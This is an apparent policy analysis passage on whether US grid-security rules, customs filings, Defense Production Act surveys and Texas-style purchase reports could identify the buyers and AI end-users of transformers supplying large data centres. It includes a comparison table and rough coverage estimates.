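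The old threat and the new one are often connected. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software could help the same foreign hackers that the 2021 order was meant to stop. Grid officials have a similar reason to ask about data centres, because a sudden change in a very large load can disturb the network.

The first objection is that Congress never decided that companies should report their computing capacity, so an official who collects this information under a grid or defence law is making that decision for Congress. A company that suspects a pretext will give the narrowest truthful answer and may sue. A successful lawsuit could also weaken the power for its original use, surveying transformer makers, which would be a serious loss to risk for a list of AI sites.

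Security powers used for AI reporting also keep the limits of their original purpose. The cloud proposal would have covered a foreign company's training run but not an identical one by an American company, because the emergency it relied on was about foreign hackers. That distinction makes sense for catching hackers, but not for finding out how much AI computing is happening in the country.

On balance, the case for reusing security powers is stronger for a single survey than for a permanent register. A survey of cluster owners fits the wording of section 705 fairly well, and a future president could not undo the answers already collected. But those answers would soon go out of date. Replies from early 2024, for example, could not include a campus first planned in 2026.

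## Could these procedures record who buys equipment for computing?

A survey of cluster owners can collect information about computers directly, whereas a grid-security procedure could cover only the transformers, breakers and turbines that a site needs first. Officials would have to infer the computers from that equipment. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to extend these procedures to AI oversight, or an argument against doing so. The comparison, estimates and arguments below are therefore original analysis, based mainly on the texts of the rules.

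Some published proposals come close to recording buyers. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues would screen import data by component and source country, but not by buyer. Baker and colleagues want states to be able to rule out hidden AI data centres, but give suppliers' documents only a minor role. The Energy Department has asked for something closer to a list of sites. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the department made a rare filing at FERC supporting continuous tracking of whether large projects open, shrink, are delayed or are cancelled. It wanted the information so that the customers who cause new power plants to be built would pay for them. The companies that Trabish found objecting to geographic restrictions were arguing about which sellers to restrict, so their objection doesn't apply to recording buyers.

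### Five questions for each procedure

The 300-megawatt campus described earlier has five 100 MVA transformers on a 138-kilovolt line. To help monitor AI data centres, a procedure has to cover those transformers and show officials, before the site starts running, whose computers they will power and whether the computers are for AI. The law also has to let officials use this information for AI oversight.

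| Procedure | Covers the equipment? | Learns the end user? | Learns the purpose? | Learns before the site runs? | Usable for AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 ban (revoked) | Only Chinese equipment near defence sites | No | No | No | No |
| 2026 order (rules pending) | Foreign equipment; customer substations unclear | Not so far | Not so far | Yes, if the buyer needs a licence | Doubtful |
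| FCC list of inverters | No | No | No | Yes, but by model | Public list has no buyers |
| CIP-013 | Electronics at major substations | No | No | Auditors usually learn later | No |
| NERC register of computing sites (proposed) | No | Owner and operator, not tenant | Computing, but not AI | Probably | Published names only |
| Grid connection files and PJM's registry | No | The applicant | Sometimes | Yes, for new sites | Needs a legal basis |
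| Commerce's 2020 transformer survey | Yes, including US-made | No | No | No | Perhaps, within government |
| Customs entries | All imports | Only if the user is the buyer | No | Usually | Only for regulation or investigations |
| Texas purchase reports | Networked equipment from listed countries | No | No | Sometimes | No route to an AI agency |
| India's import permission (2020 terms) | Imports for the power system | Not required | Power-system use only | Yes | Unclear |
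| Cloud customer checks (proposed) | No | Foreign customers | Large training runs | Rarely | Yes, but no final rule |
| AI cluster notices (proposed, then dropped) | No | The cluster's owner | Large training runs | Up to six months before | Yes, but no current basis |

None of the twelve procedures provides the information to answer all five questions. Customs entries cover every imported transformer but often name an intermediary. The cluster notices would have named the computing company, but they did not cover transformers.

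If the buyer named on a transformer order were a developer that leases out its data centres, an official would know that the equipment was for a data centre, but not who would use the data centre. Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026) describes one such developer, STACK Infrastructure, which builds data centres and leases them to cloud companies.

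The legal question in the last column is less settled than the others. The 2026 order, as published in the Federal Register, does not limit how the Energy Department may use information it has lawfully collected, so sharing companies' answers with another agency might be easier to defend than asking the question for AI purposes. Companies would probably object that these answers are trade secrets.

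### Four ways to supply the same campus

Suppose first that a developer imports five Chinese transformers for its own substation. The manufacturer knows the transformers' ratings and delivery address, and probably the kind of load. The grid operator and the local utility have known the site's size and location since the developer asked for a connection. Customs learns the manufacturer's name, the developer's name and the transformers' size class when the ship arrives.

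The Energy Department learns of the purchase only if the developer needs a licence or the department investigates, and both depend on whether its rules cover customer substations. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reads the order as covering equipment at 69 kilovolts and above, but generally not equipment at industrial sites or in commercial buildings. A data centre's substation fits both descriptions, so it is unclear whether the order covers it. In Texas, ERCOT would receive no purchase report because the developer is only a customer. The tenant's name appears in the lease, which may not exist yet when the developer buys the equipment.

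The 2026 order is most concerned with this kind of purchase, which is rare. UA.News' *Rystad* (2026), a second-hand summary of an analysis by the consultancy Rystad Energy, puts China's share of American transformer imports at 3 per cent by value in the year to June 2026.

South Korea, Mexico and Canada together supplied 48 per cent of the value, so a more typical buyer is a utility importing five South Korean transformers for a substation it will own. Customs would see the name of the utility or of the manufacturer's American subsidiary. The Energy Department would have no reason to look at the purchase unless a critical part came from a targeted country or the Secretary had designated the maker. At 138 kilovolts, the utility probably wouldn't need a CIP-013 file either. The utility has both the transformer contract and the customer's connection request, which together contain almost everything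 a monitor would want except the tenant's name, but no procedure requires it to combine them.

In the third version, the cloud company that will operate the campus buys five transformers from an American factory. The buyer of record may also be the end user, which would make the order unusually informative, but no federal procedure routinely collects it. The finished transformers have no customs entry, and although imported cores may have one, it would name the transformer factory as the buyer. IEEPA does not apply if no foreign party has an interest in the sale, though it might if the factory were Hyundai's in Alabama. Commerce could compel the manufacturer to disclose the order, but it is not running a survey. Again, the grid operator would know about the site, but the federal government might not.

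The last version of the campus generates its own power from gas and has, at most, a small grid connection. Six 50 MW turbines would carry the load, and a careful operator with no grid to fall back on would install at least two more. If each generator has its own transformer and runs at a power factor of 0.95, that transformer needs a capacity of

50 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 53 MVA.

The campus therefore needs no large power transformers. The 2026 order lists generation turbines, but a plant that supplies only its own computers is not needed for the grid's reliability, so the order probably doesn't cover it. NERC's proposed register and PJM's registry both depend on a large grid connection. FERC's June proceedings deal with generation built alongside data centres, as Broadband Breakfast reports, but only for facilities that use the grid.

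If the turbines are imported, customs learns who bought them. Otherwise the American manufacturer knows, although an energy company may have placed the order, as Chevron reportedly did before it signed with Microsoft. The best records of this campus come from air-pollution permitting and gas supply, not grid security. Gas turbines on this scale normally need an air-pollution permit before construction starts, and the application, which is usually public, gives the owner, the site and the capacity. The pipeline company also has to know how much gas the site will burn. Neither the permitting agency nor the pipeline company needs to know which company will rent the computers.

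### Estimating how many purchases a change would cover

How much of the market a new question would cover depends mostly on where transformers come from. In Commerce's 2019 data, imports made up just over 80 per cent of large power transformers. If China's share of those imports is 3 per cent, Chinese transformers account for about

0.80 × 0.03 = 2.4 per cent

of purchases. This is only a rough guide. The two figures are several years apart, and Rystad's covers transformers of every size.

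A rule can also cover a purchase without identifying the user, because the buyer of record may not be the end user. If the two were the same in half of all cases, a rule that covered 80 per cent of purchases would name the user in 40 per cent of all purchases. No figure appears to have been published for how often they are the same.

### An end-use question on Energy Department forms

The easiest change would be to add a few questions to the licence application that the Energy Department has yet to publish. The department could ask which site the equipment will supply, who will use the power and whether the load is for AI. The White House order on data-centre permitting already defines a "Data Center Project" as one with more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work such as training and inference (running a finished model).

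The department could use the order's licensing clause to include these questions in the rules due in December. It would probably also need approval from the White House budget office, as agencies generally do before asking ten or more people the same questions. According to McGuireWoods, the department asked for comments on the requirements for licence applications, so the form's contents were still open in September.

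Few buyers would fill in the form, because they need a licence only for a purchase that the order would otherwise prohibit. Those purchases account for about 2 or 3 per cent of large transformers, and the share would be smaller if buyers avoided Chinese suppliers. It would rise if the department decided that the order covers South Korean or Mexican manufacturers with Chinese parts or capital, which UA.News describes as an open question.

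Such a form would work better for batteries. China supplied half of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in the same period, and Troutman Pepper Locke adds that storage systems assembled in the United States often contain Chinese cells. A campus with a large battery might therefore have to apply for a licence even if its transformers came from South Korea. Solar farms and utilities buy the same batteries, so the form would still need a question about the load.

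Prequalification could cover more transformers, but the department would have to ask a different question, because the applicant is often a manufacturer that doesn't yet know who its customers will be. The department could make prequalified manufacturers report their American deliveries each quarter, including the buyer and site for each. If every manufacturer in South Korea, Mexico and Canada joined, the reports would cover roughly 38 per cent of large-transformer purchases, assuming that those countries' share of large units matches their 48 per cent share of all transformer imports. However, a manufacturer with no link to a targeted country can already sell freely, so it may decide that being on the list isn't worth reporting its deliveries.

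An end-use question fails mainly because it is asked too early. A developer that buys transformers two and a half years ahead can honestly answer that it has no tenant. The order lets the Secretary attach conditions to an approval, which Troutman Pepper Locke compares to the terms that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States sets for risky foreign investments. One condition could be a duty to report the tenant later. But the order allows conditions only to reduce the risks it identifies, so the department would have to explain how the tenant's identity affects the grid.

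### Customer substations in equipment inventories

The 2026 order requires the Secretary to recommend ways to inventory risky equipment already in the bulk-power system. The department could include customer-owned substations in such an inventory. To cover a data centre's substation, it would first need a rule that places the substation within the bulk-power system, and then a requirement that the owner report the equipment in it.

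Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-power system executive order adds a new grid supply chain compliance layer* (2026) points out that the order defines the bulk-power system in its own terms, which are similar to the Federal Power Act's but not the same. The department therefore has some freedom in how it classifies customers' equipment, as long as it leaves out local distribution. The order's lower voltage limit would also be useful, because a 60-megawatt data centre on a 69-kilovolt line would fall outside NERC's proposed register but could appear in this inventory.

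Companies may already have some of the data on file. Troutman Pepper Locke advises companies to identify equipment in service or on order that has links to China, and to document when each transaction began. A company that followed this advice could fill in much of an inventory form without new research.

An inventory limited to risky equipment from targeted countries would cover only a few per cent of new purchases, plus older Chinese transformers still in use. If it covered all foreign-made equipment, it could include around 80 per cent of the large transformers in customer substations. The main problem is that an inventory lists equipment already in place, when the building is already easy to see. A transformer can also last for decades while tenants change, so an entry that was correct in 2028 could name the wrong user by 2031 unless the owner had to update it.

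### A reporting duty under IEEPA

The Secretary could require every importer of a transformer above a set capacity to report the maker, rating, buyer, site and load soon after signing the contract. The order delegates the President's IEEPA powers, so this would require a rule or general order from the department but not a new statute.

Based on 2019 figures, the duty would cover about 80 per cent of large power transformers, and perhaps a few more from foreign-owned factories in the United States. A threshold of 50 MVA would also cover the gas-powered campus's 53 MVA units if they were imported. But they might well be made in the United States, because American factories supplied more than three-quarters of liquid-filled transformers below 100 MVA in 2019.

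The department has never run anything like this. It was able to notify the utilities bound by its December 2020 ban individually, but it has no obvious list of the developers, contractors and brokers who import transformers. It would also need Customs and Border Protection to tell it who had failed to report.

The reports would probably not name the AI developer, which is the main failure, because the name is hard to connect with the threat to the grid. But the department could probably ask whether the load is a data centre, because the President cited data centres when he declared the emergency.

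### Customs data for an AI agency

Customs and Border Protection already has the name of each imported transformer's consignee and could pass it to an agency responsible for AI. No agency is the obvious recipient, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security is the most likely because it proposed the cluster notices. The bureau would need a legal reason to receive the entries, such as a regulatory duty or an investigation, and an agreement with the customs agency, both of which Congress could provide.

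This would cover the same imports as a reporting duty under IEEPA, which are about 80 per cent of large transformers and 25 to 30 per cent of distribution transformers. Importers already have to file entries, so no company would have to fill in another form, and the reporting would continue after the emergency ends.

The main problem is that the consignee is often a contractor or a utility, so the agency would have someone to contact but wouldn't know who will use the transformers. It would also get the consignee's name only when the transformers reached port.

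An extra field in customs filings would help show what a transformer is for. The filing system can carry additional data for agencies that regulate particular goods, and importers of food or medical products may have to state an intended use. A short list of codes for transformers could separate data centres from factories, power stations and utility networks. For the South Korean transformers in the second example, though, the utility could truthfully choose "utility network", and the filing would not identify the campus.

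### Texas-style purchase reports nationwide

Congress could require power companies nationwide to report purchases, as Texas does. Regional grid operators might do part of this by changing their own rules with FERC's approval, but much of the South-East and the West has no such operator.

A word-for-word copy of the Texas law would cover less than the 2.4 per cent estimated above, because it would include only networked equipment from listed countries, bought by registered companies. It would also have the same gaps as the Texas form, and probably some of the same late filing.

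A wider version would be much more useful. The Texas law doesn't depend on an emergency or on a foreign interest in the purchase, so Congress could apply the same method to every large transformer, wherever it was made, and to every customer above 50 megawatts. That would cover nearly all purchases for large grid-connected sites, including the American-made transformers that the other four changes miss. The main drawback is that it would require a new act of Congress, and if Congress were willing to pass a law about large computing sites, it could simply require their owners to report the computers.

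### The case for using what exists

These changes would build on existing procedures. NERC's auditors know how to compare a company's plans with its purchases, and ERCOT already checks ownership data every week. Texas has a working form. The federal licence form is still being written, so adding a question now would be cheaper than changing the form later. The legal duties carry penalties, which a voluntary scheme would lack.

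The Energy Department also has contacts among utilities, states and equipment manufacturers, and says in the announcement of its September webinar that it is working with them on the new order. The department's *Powering America’s AI Future* describes an effort to use backup generators at data centres to prevent blackouts in emergencies, which gives the department a reason to know where those data centres are. In 2025, its *Accelerating Speed to Power/Winning the Artificial Intelligence Race* asked utilities, grid operators and others for detailed information about growing demand, but they did not have to answer.

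Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Grid specialists are in short supply. Broadband Breakfast reports that Chelle Izzi, chief commercial officer of the Californian utility PG&E, told a September conference that her company couldn't hire transmission planners fast enough. The department also promotes AI data centres. This gives companies that want its help a reason to talk to it, but it may also make the department reluctant to press them with questions they dislike.

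Officials can also use equipment records to check what a company has declared, without knowing the tenant's name. If a developer reports a 100-megawatt site but has bought 500 MVA of transformers, an official has good reason to ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a planned expansion.

### The objections, and how far they can be answered

Grid-security rules require information about sellers because the danger comes from them. Adding questions about buyers could look like adding a separate programme to the same form. The best reply is that both programmes need information on the site, the capacity and the broad type of load, since these affect how much damage a faulty transformer would do. This reasoning does not justify asking about the tenant, so it only partly answers the objection.

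American-made transformers are a more serious gap, since neither IEEPA nor customs covers an all-American sale. Commerce could fill it by using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to survey the handful of companies that make large transformers in the United States about their current orders, including buyers and delivery addresses. This survey would be far smaller than the 2020 one, so it should cost very little. Together with import data, it could cover nearly all large transformers, as long as Congress keeps section 705 in force. Smaller transformers come from many more factories and would be much harder to track.

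Restrictions may also push buyers towards purchases that no official sees. *When the rules change faster than the project* (pv magazine, 2026) already provides some evidence of this, describing a developer, Levona, that reopened its procurement after the August order and began looking for alternatives. A buyer who switches from a Chinese transformer to an American one no longer appears in either the licensing system or the customs data. The remedy is to separate reporting from restriction, so that buyers answer the same questions about every large transformer and gain nothing by switching. A customs field or a manufacturers' survey could do this, but a licence form could not.

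Emergency orders can lapse, as the 2020 order did. When President Biden suspended it, he told the Energy Secretary and the White House budget director to consider recommending a replacement, according to the Department of Energy, but no replacement came until August 2026. If the order behind the extension lapsed, the government would keep the answers it had already collected, and a list of transformers delivered in 2027 and 2028 could still be useful in 2030. The extension could therefore work for a one-time collection, but a continuing register needs a permanent law, which customs entries and section 215 standards already have.

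Utilities share details of their weaknesses with NERC and the Energy Department because they expect those details to be used to protect the grid. If the same files were used for AI oversight, lawyers would advise utilities to write less down, and an agency that lost the industry's trust would find it hard to regain. Companies are also tired of answering overlapping questions. Martin calls the accumulation of different foreign-ownership definitions a growing challenge for foreign commerce, and an AI question would add another definition.

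Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit this kind of damage. They would confine monitoring to large-scale computing (thousands of AI chips running for several months), and they advise caution with monitoring systems that double as enforcement tools. The 2026 order illustrates the danger, because the official who receives a purchase report could also block the purchase. The best reply to the trust objection is therefore to send site data to an office that has no power over equipment, and to leave vulnerability files out of the arrangement. Companies might still not trust this separation, and a later administration could end it.

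American import records don't cover equipment shipped to a data centre campus in Malaysia or the Gulf, even if an American company will use the campus. Public trade statistics are a partial substitute. Countries share the first six digits of their customs codes, and code 8504.23 covers liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA. South Korea's export figures, for example, can show a jump in transformer shipments to a particular country, but not who bought them or why. To identify buyers, the United States would need to get records from the exporting country's government or ask American companies about their sites abroad.
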